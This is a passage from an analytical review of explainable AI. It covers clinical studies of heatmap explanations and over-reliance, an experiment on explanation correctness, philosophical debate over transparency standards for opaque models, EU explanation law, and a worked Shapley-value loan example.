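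A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. It tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists who used an improved version of the system. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the system's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations, a statistically significant gain of 2.8 points. The researchers suggest that the result differed from 2024 because the new system was more accurate and displayed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them, and because participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust as they worked.

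Every dermatologist saw the images first with the diagnosis alone and later with the explanation, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images a second time rather than from the explanation. The researchers reply that doctors rarely remember medical images, but they had no comparison group that saw the diagnosis alone both times. The gain was also small. Each dermatologist judged 16 images, so 2.8 points is less than half an image per person.

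The two studies may be consistent, since a true benefit of 1 or 2 points would fit both. Their significance tests imply that the 2025 result is compatible with a benefit of roughly 0.6 to 5 points, and the 2024 result with anything from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.8.

### Heatmaps for surgeons and geneticists

Ordinary heatmaps have done less well. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons, most still in training, to distinguish the most aggressive type of glioma, a brain tumour, from less aggressive ones. For each of up to 25 scans, the surgeons gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and answered again, then saw a SmoothGrad heatmap and gave a final answer. The researchers had chosen SmoothGrad from 16 attribution methods because it scored best for faithfulness.

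The surgeons' average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's answer, and to 88.5% when they also saw the map. The second increase was not statistically significant, and the AI alone scored 88.0%. If the maps had helped them recognise when to overrule the AI, the surgeons should have clearly outperformed it. Jin and colleagues think the maps failed because they included no explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features.

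After seeing the map, surgeons changed only 13 of 759 answers, and four of those changes (31%) were wrong. They had earlier changed 44 answers after seeing the AI's answer, and eight of those changes (18%) were wrong. Thirteen changes are too few to conclude that maps prompt worse decisions than predictions do. The maps also had little chance to change the surgeons' answers, because the surgeons saw them only after having two chances to settle on an answer.

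The surgeons' trust in the AI didn't depend much on the maps either. On a scale from 0 to 10, it averaged 5.3 at the start, 6.7 after they read how accurate the AI had been in tests, and 6.6 after they had used the predictions and maps on all the scans. About two-thirds of the surgeons asked for an explanation in fewer than 30% of cases, though they were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the AI.

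Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, found that maps can affect people's confidence without improving their decisions. They asked 31 medical geneticists to identify genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of faces, six of which the AI had misclassified. Eighteen geneticists saw only the AI's predictions, while the other 13 also saw saliency maps and scores for regions such as the eyes and mouth. When the AI was wrong, its advice reduced accuracy by 21 percentage points in both groups. Confidence fell by 0.15 points on a five-point scale in the group with maps and by 0.06 in the other group. The maps may have made the geneticists slightly more doubtful, but with such small groups the difference in confidence is uncertain.

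### The wider evidence on over-reliance

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of an AI's output. Attribution methods were by far the most common, appearing in 37 of the studies. The table covers the studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive results |
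|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Avoiding over-reliance | 6 | 2 |

The figure for diagnostic decisions is probably too favourable to explanations. The review cites the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% as one of its positive results, but most of that came from the AI's answer, not the map. The review also reports that a study of a facial tool with 31 geneticists found high satisfaction with saliency maps, but Sümer and colleagues, who apparently ran that study, say that users were sceptical of them. Most of the studies were small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias.

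Few studies have examined over-reliance, and their results are discouraging for heatmaps. In one, 10 clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even in cases that had been deliberately misclassified. In the largest experiment that Ud Din and colleagues found, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without added numerical information. The review discusses this experiment separately from the 51 studies because its explanations were designed by hand. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to saliency explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

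Doctors may also ignore the AI. When 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for COVID-19 chest X-rays during their normal work, they didn't change their diagnoses, even though the model was accurate. A trial of a different system at three centres reported a significant improvement, so the setting and display design probably matter.

Both positive results on over-reliance came from displays designed to make clinicians reconsider. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases instead of a heatmap. These designs may work better because they give clinicians something to compare. But the studies had only 10 and 16 participants, so the results justify larger trials but not yet replacing every heatmap.

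Doctors' preferences can't settle whether explanations improve their judgement. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians preferred a box around the finding together with a written report, but half of them trusted false diagnoses across all the types of explanation in the survey.

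Measured over-reliance also depends on which answers are counted as correct. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) found over-reliance in 15.6% of trials when it compared participants' answers with the original labels of 50 images. The figure fell to 7.8% when it used independent radiologists' judgements instead and kept only the 27 unambiguous images. Part of the fall may come from dropping the difficult images. Still, some participants who seemed to accept the AI's mistakes had agreed with a correct answer because the original label was wrong, and some answers that had been counted as correct were wrong.

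### Whether more faithful maps are easier to learn from

The maps in these studies may not have been accurate enough. To test how much accuracy matters, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, created a task in which they could set the maps' accuracy exactly. They drew wavy lines from random steps, then assigned each line to a class by adding a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random place. The random steps produced other peaks and valleys of a similar size, so people couldn't easily see which one had been added.

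The researchers presented the classes as an AI's decisions, although no real AI was involved. A heatmap showed people where to look on each line but not whether to look for a peak or a valley. For one group, the heatmap was centred on the right stretch. For the others, the researchers slid it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch. Its colours and smoothness stayed the same, so people couldn't tell from its appearance how accurate it was.

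Each of the 200 participants practised predicting the AI's decision on 20 lines and learned its actual decision after each prediction. They then predicted its decisions for 20 new lines without feedback, where random guessing would be right half the time. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | People who named the right pattern |
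|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% correctness than at 100% (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2). The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data fit anything from a loss of nearly 15 points to a gain of nearly 2. Reducing correctness from 70% to 55% made little difference. Baer and colleagues think people can no longer learn from the heatmap below some threshold between 100% and 70%.

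Individual scores support this. When the heatmaps were fully correct, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, while many others did little better than guessing. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 15. Less accurate heatmaps reduced the number of people who learned to predict the model's decisions, instead of making everyone slightly worse. The average score didn't fall further when heatmap accuracy went below 70%, but this is weaker evidence for a threshold, because the average at 70% was already close to guessing and had little room to fall.

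Even people who predicted well did not always describe the rule correctly. Of the 23 successful participants with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine described something else and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, or found another way to use the heatmap. People's own sense of understanding was also a weak guide to whether they understood the AI. In the group with the least accurate heatmaps, 37% said they understood how it worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully correct ones.

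These results give developers reason to be cautious when ranking attribution methods by faithfulness scores, such as those from deletion tests. A method that often highlights the wrong place is unlikely to teach people much about a model, but when two methods both score fairly well, users won't necessarily learn more from the one with the slightly higher score. Baer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Colin and colleagues in which people learned from saliency maps to predict a model's outputs. Methods with higher correctness scores did not clearly help more, and on some collections of images they seemed to help less. Because the methods in that experiment also differed in complexity and appearance, Baer and colleagues varied only the position of the heatmap.

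Developers can't convert their own scores into these percentages, because Baer and colleagues measured overlap with a known location, not the effect of deleting pixels. Their task also had one simple rule and an AI that was always right, so a heatmap that correctly showed what the AI used also showed the right evidence. In a hospital, a model can use the wrong evidence, as the biased models in the *JAMA* trial seem to have done, and a correct heatmap would then point to that evidence.

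Making explanations look more sensible is also risky. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) explained an AI's insulin doses using an extension of Shapley values that also scores pairs of features. They then adjusted the explanations to agree with medical knowledge. For example, they discouraged explanations in which a rise in blood glucose lowered the dose. If the dosing model did lower the dose in response to a rise in glucose, the adjusted explanation would tend to hide this fault from the doctor.

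Eight clinicians tried the system. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 when they saw the AI's dose and 0.89 when they also saw explanations. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant, but the clinicians' confidence rose at each step, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10. When He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones, the benefits shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors. So the clinicians were paying attention to the explanations but did not reliably reject the faulty ones.

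### What developers and clinicians need

Baer and colleagues tested whether people could predict a model's output. That skill is useful to a developer who wants to know how the model will behave on new data. A doctor can already see the output and has to decide whether it is right for one patient, so an explanation could help people predict outputs and still be of little use in a clinic. Ud Din and colleagues report that AI experts often prioritize transparency and being able to trace how a system works, while clinicians want help making decisions and keeping patients safe.

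The two groups may also want different things from the same map. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed saliency maps for a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. They complained that the maps were "very broad and generic" and highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

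A highlight in an irrelevant place distracts a radiologist or gives them a reason to ignore the AI, but it may be the most useful part of the map for a developer, because it suggests what to edit in an intervention test. Tidying the maps for radiologists could remove that clue. It may be better to keep the maps as they are for auditing the model and give doctors a different display, such as named features or similar past cases, once a trial has shown that it helps them catch the AI's mistakes.

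## How much explanation to require of an opaque model

A loan officer who turns an applicant down usually gives a reason or two, and nobody asks what the officer's brain was doing. When a neural network makes the same decision, many people want to know how it works inside. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that this standard is unrealistically high, possibly because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

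Zerilli and colleagues think people should have a right to an explanation, but they object to demands for a full account of a model's inner workings. In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords wrote that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Judges and doctors could hardly meet that standard, and it might keep accurate systems out of the courts and hospitals that could gain most from them. Zerilli and colleagues would accept from a machine the kind of explanation people give one another. This could be a list of the factors that influenced the decision, which is roughly what attribution scores provide, or a statement of what would have changed it.

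### Whether people and machines should meet the same standard

The reasons people give for their choices are not always faithful. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the switch, and they sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

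The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argued that scientists can't rationally trust results from an opaque model, because nobody can take informed responsibility for the choices inside it. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that this would also rule out trusting scientists, since their minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist might support a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to protein deposits called plaques on a brain scan, and by mentioning their training on thousands of scans and their good record. Peters considers these strong reasons to accept the diagnosis, although nobody has checked what went on in the radiologist's brain. Peters thinks explanation methods could in principle justify a model's output in the same way.

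The comparison makes heatmaps look more informative than they are. The radiologist names the plaques, so colleagues can dispute whether they are there and whether they indicate the disease. A heatmap only marks part of the brain, so colleagues have to guess what the model detected there. But researchers can test a model more thoroughly than a person, because they can run it on a thousand edited copies of the same scan without the earlier copies affecting its later answers.

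Some philosophers defend a higher standard for machines because giving a reason commits a person to it. When Johansson's team asked people to choose between the same faces again, those who had been tricked tended to pick the face they had defended. A loan officer who blames a refusal on the applicant's short time in a job will face complaints if the next applicant with the same history gets a loan. An explanation from LIME has no such effect on the model. If LIME lists age as the reason when the model really used ethnicity, the model will go on using ethnicity.

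A model with fixed parameters applies its rule more consistently than any person would, but that rule may differ from the reason someone gave for the model's output. The bank that uses the model could make the missing commitment itself: it could regularly test whether the model behaves as the bank says in its letters to customers, and take responsibility for any mismatch.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people may be as opaque as machines but argues that human opacity is safer. Human minds evolved slowly in similar surroundings, so people's hidden mental processes are much alike and we have long experience of their results. Models change quickly and learn from very different data for different purposes, which makes their errors harder to anticipate. Hill's extreme example is a powerful AI that might turn the universe into paper clips, which no human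 official would choose to do. A more ordinary worry is that opaque models will discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect than people's continuing, predictable racism.

The COVID-19 classifiers that responded to the position of a patient's shoulders support Hill's point about unfamiliar errors. Such errors are a reason to ask for more evidence about a model, but an explanation is only one kind of evidence. Hill also warns that a plausible after-the-fact explanation may hide what a model is doing. A hospital that shares Hill's worry should therefore want tests on unusual cases, and should value explanations only if they are faithful.

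Others defend the double standard because people can inspect and change a machine's design, which they can't do with a brain. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, after flight software responded to a faulty sensor reading by pushing the aircraft's nose down. A human-style reason, such as "the nose seemed too high", would have been true of the software but of little use for preventing another crash. It was more useful to know that the software relied heavily on a single sensor, because its makers could change that. A neural network is harder to inspect, since people can read its parameters without understanding them, but its makers can still report which data, labels and tests they chose.

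The fact that people are opaque too doesn't settle how much explanation to require of a model. If more information about a model is easy to provide and could prevent harm, it makes little sense to withhold it just because a person couldn't provide the same about their own decisions. Which information is worth providing depends on who will use it and for what.

### What developers and regulators need

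Developers need to find faults before a model affects anyone. Peters says they are not in the dark about whether an explanation is right, and lists six kinds of check:

- comparing explanations of several models trained on the same data
- comparing methods such as LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on one model
- masking the highlighted features and measuring the model's performance
- creating altered inputs to test which features cause the output
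- adding noise to see whether the explanation stays the same
- measuring how sensitive the output is to small changes in the highlighted features

Peters argues that no single method is foolproof but that together they can give developers confidence. However, intervention tests are much better evidence than agreement between attribution methods or the stability of an explanation. Several attribution methods can share a weakness, as they did in the watermark experiment, and an explanation can be stable but wrong.

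Attribution scores are easier to use when the features have names. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital. Its developers had given it many variables without selecting them first, and a closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The prediction may be accurate as long as families and hospitals keep calling priests at the same stage. If the custom changed, doctors might act too slowly or treat patients unnecessarily. A developer who saw "priest's visit" near the top of a list of attribution scores would know what to investigate.

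A saliency map can help a developer look for faults, but it isn't enough on its own. Koskinen thinks developers can be morally responsible for an opaque model without being able to take informed responsibility for how it reaches its conclusions. Peters thinks this excuses them too easily, because they choose the training data, test the model and can retrain it when a test reveals a problem. Peters seems right, and a developer who never checked whether the model relied on a shortcut can't use its opacity as an excuse.

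A regulator has to decide whether a product is safe enough for wide use. Abgrall and colleagues list what doctors should know about a model before they use it, and a regulator could use much the same list. It includes the model's purpose and intended patients, where the data came from, how the model performed in real clinics and across different groups, when it is likely to fail, and who will monitor it. Attribution scores could help with one other item on the list, the main variables the model uses and their medical relevance. A regulator would learn very little from a few heatmaps chosen by the maker. Thousands of maps from a random sample of patients, together with the results of intervention tests, would be useful supporting evidence, but they wouldn't show that patients did better.

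### What doctors need in order to answer for a decision

Doctors have to justify their decisions to patients, even when a model made the recommendation. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, compares two views of what doctors need to do this. Ghassemi and colleagues hold that it is enough for researchers to have properly validated the system. The other view is that the doctor also needs an explanation of the particular output.

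Holm argues that validation is not enough when a doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. In an example from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate and describe the side effects to expect, but can't say why this operation is likely to work better than the alternatives. She may reasonably feel that she doesn't know enough to agree to it.

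A doctor can still assess whether a system's validated reliability is a good reason to rely on it. The doctor can read the trial, check whether its participants resembled this patient, and tell her how often the system's recommendations turned out well. Holm accepts that this may be enough for some decisions. Abgrall and colleagues mention a system that forecasts low blood pressure during surgery from the shape of the arterial pressure wave. They report that its predictions are effective, although it selects its variables from millions of candidates and offers no straightforward physiological explanation.

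The woman with breast cancer mainly lacks information about the treatments, such as how long women like her live after each operation, how often the cancer returns, and how certain these estimates are. Attribution scores for the model's ranking don't contain this information. If tumour size got the highest score, she would know that it influenced the recommendation, but not what she would gain from the larger operation. Holm's example is therefore a better argument for giving patients medical reasons than for giving doctors saliency maps.

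Holm recognises that a heatmap doesn't show what the model found in the bright area, and suggests adding a written description of the important features. That would help only if the description was faithful to the model's reasoning, and a fluent but false description might mislead a doctor more than a vague heatmap would.

Like Hatherley and colleagues, Holm defends simplified explanations by comparing them with idealised scientific models, such as the ideal gas law. But physicists know when the gas law is accurate enough because they have tested it under many conditions. Holm says the real challenge is to produce explanations that meet a similar standard.

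Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, give a different reason for wanting explanations. They imagine a doctor who favours one treatment and finds that a model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this, learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes her mind. In another case, she might find that the model had made a rare mistake and keep to her original plan. If the model gave only its recommendation, she could accept or reject it but would learn nothing from the disagreement.

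Lim and colleagues limit this argument to models that people can read and to explanations that match an opaque model very closely. They accept that no such explanation may be possible for the most accurate models. They also weigh transparency against accuracy, so a hospital could still choose an opaque model that performed much better. Their argument depends on real doctors being able to use explanations as the doctor they imagine does, but in trials so far, heatmaps have seldom helped doctors catch a model's mistakes. A heatmap could do what Lim and colleagues want only if it was faithful and the doctor could tell from it what the model had found. A list of named variables is more likely to meet the second condition.

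### What European law gives the person affected

When a computer rejects someone's loan application, that person needs to know whether the decision rests on a mistake, whether to challenge it and what to do next. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions, including how they work and what the consequences may be. Abgrall and colleagues reported in 2024 that experts disagreed about whether this requirement amounted to a right to an explanation.

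In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people subject to automated decisions can ask for an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. The case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), concerned a customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. The court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

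The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's credit. Article 13, as mentioned earlier, requires the output to be interpretable to users. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 86 lets the affected person ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for these organisations, the system's maker doesn't have to answer such requests but must supply the information needed to do so.

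In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. These were the dates as of December 2026:

| Rule | Who explains to whom | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation that makes an automated decision, to the person affected | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The system's maker, to the organisation using it | 2 December 2027 for credit assessment, 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
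| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system, to the person affected | Apparently since 2 August 2026 |

The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses with the 2027 date, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives the later date for medical devices. The date for Article 86 is less clear. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable, postpones the part that contains Article 13 but doesn't list the chapter that contains Article 86 among the exceptions to the general starting date. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed part. A borrower who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 might therefore face a dispute over whether it applied yet.

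None of these rules requires an organisation to use saliency maps, SHAP or any other attribution method. Abgrall and colleagues note that the AI Act sets no specific level of explainability and relies on documentation and information for users instead of explanation tools. The rules also set no test of faithfulness. The Court of Justice came closest when it used the word "actually", which rules out a plausible account of principles that the model did not apply. But the court did not say how an organisation should show that its account is accurate, and a bank could choose a method that scores well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another.

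### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's model starts every applicant at 100 points and approves anyone with at least 70. It takes off 30 points for a missed payment in the past two years, 10 for less than a year in the current job, and another 20 if both are true.

| Applicant's record | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 100 | Approved |
| New job only | 90 | Approved |
| Missed payment only | 70 | Approved |
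| Both | 40 | Refused |

A woman with a missed payment and a new job applies, and the bank refuses her. It explains the decision with Shapley values, using an applicant with neither problem as the baseline. The missed payment lowers her total by 30 points if the bank counts it first and by 50 if it counts it second, so its Shapley value is the average, −40. The new job lowers her total by 10 points if counted first and 30 if counted second, so its value is −20. The two values add up to −60, the difference between her total and the baseline's.

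She learns from this explanation that both facts counted against her and that together they account for the whole difference. If she never missed a payment, she knows which record to correct. This is more than she would learn from a letter that said only that she had failed a credit check.

She can't safely use the scores to plan her next application. She needs 30 more points. Waiting until she has been in the job for a year would bring her to 70 points, because it would also remove the penalty for having both problems, and the bank would approve the loan. But the new job has a score of only −20, so she might conclude that waiting would bring her to 60, which is too few. The scores are correct Shapley values, but they divide a total between two facts and don't measure what happens when one of them changes. The impossibility theorem described earlier shows that this problem isn't limited to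 this small example.

The scores also depend on the baseline, and a bank could use this to hide discrimination. If its model took points off for a foreign nationality and the bank used only people of an applicant's own nationality as the baseline, her nationality would get a score of 0. She would need to know the baseline before she could conclude that the model had ignored a feature.

The scores also do not show that the refusal was justified. *Justifiability and AI* separates the reasons that motivate a decision from the reasons that would make it a good one. The paper was written about algorithms that approximate opaque models, but the distinction also applies to exact scores like these. They correctly show that the new job lowered her total. She would need evidence about other borrowers to find out whether people in new jobs are really less likely to repay, and an argument about whether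 it is fair to refuse them for it.

The bank could answer her practical question by running the model again with one fact changed. It could write to her, "With a year in your current job and the same record otherwise, you would have qualified." The Court of Justice said this kind of information might be enough, and it is easier to understand than −40 and −20. It wouldn't be a promise, because by the time she applies again, the bank may have replaced the model, and her income or debts may have changed.

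With a model this small, the bank could send her the table of points and decisions. She could then work out both routes to approval and see that the model doesn't use her nationality. Rudin proposes that companies report how well readable models perform on the same task. If such a report showed that a table like this predicted repayment about as well as the bank's opaque model, the bank would have little reason to send her attribution scores instead.
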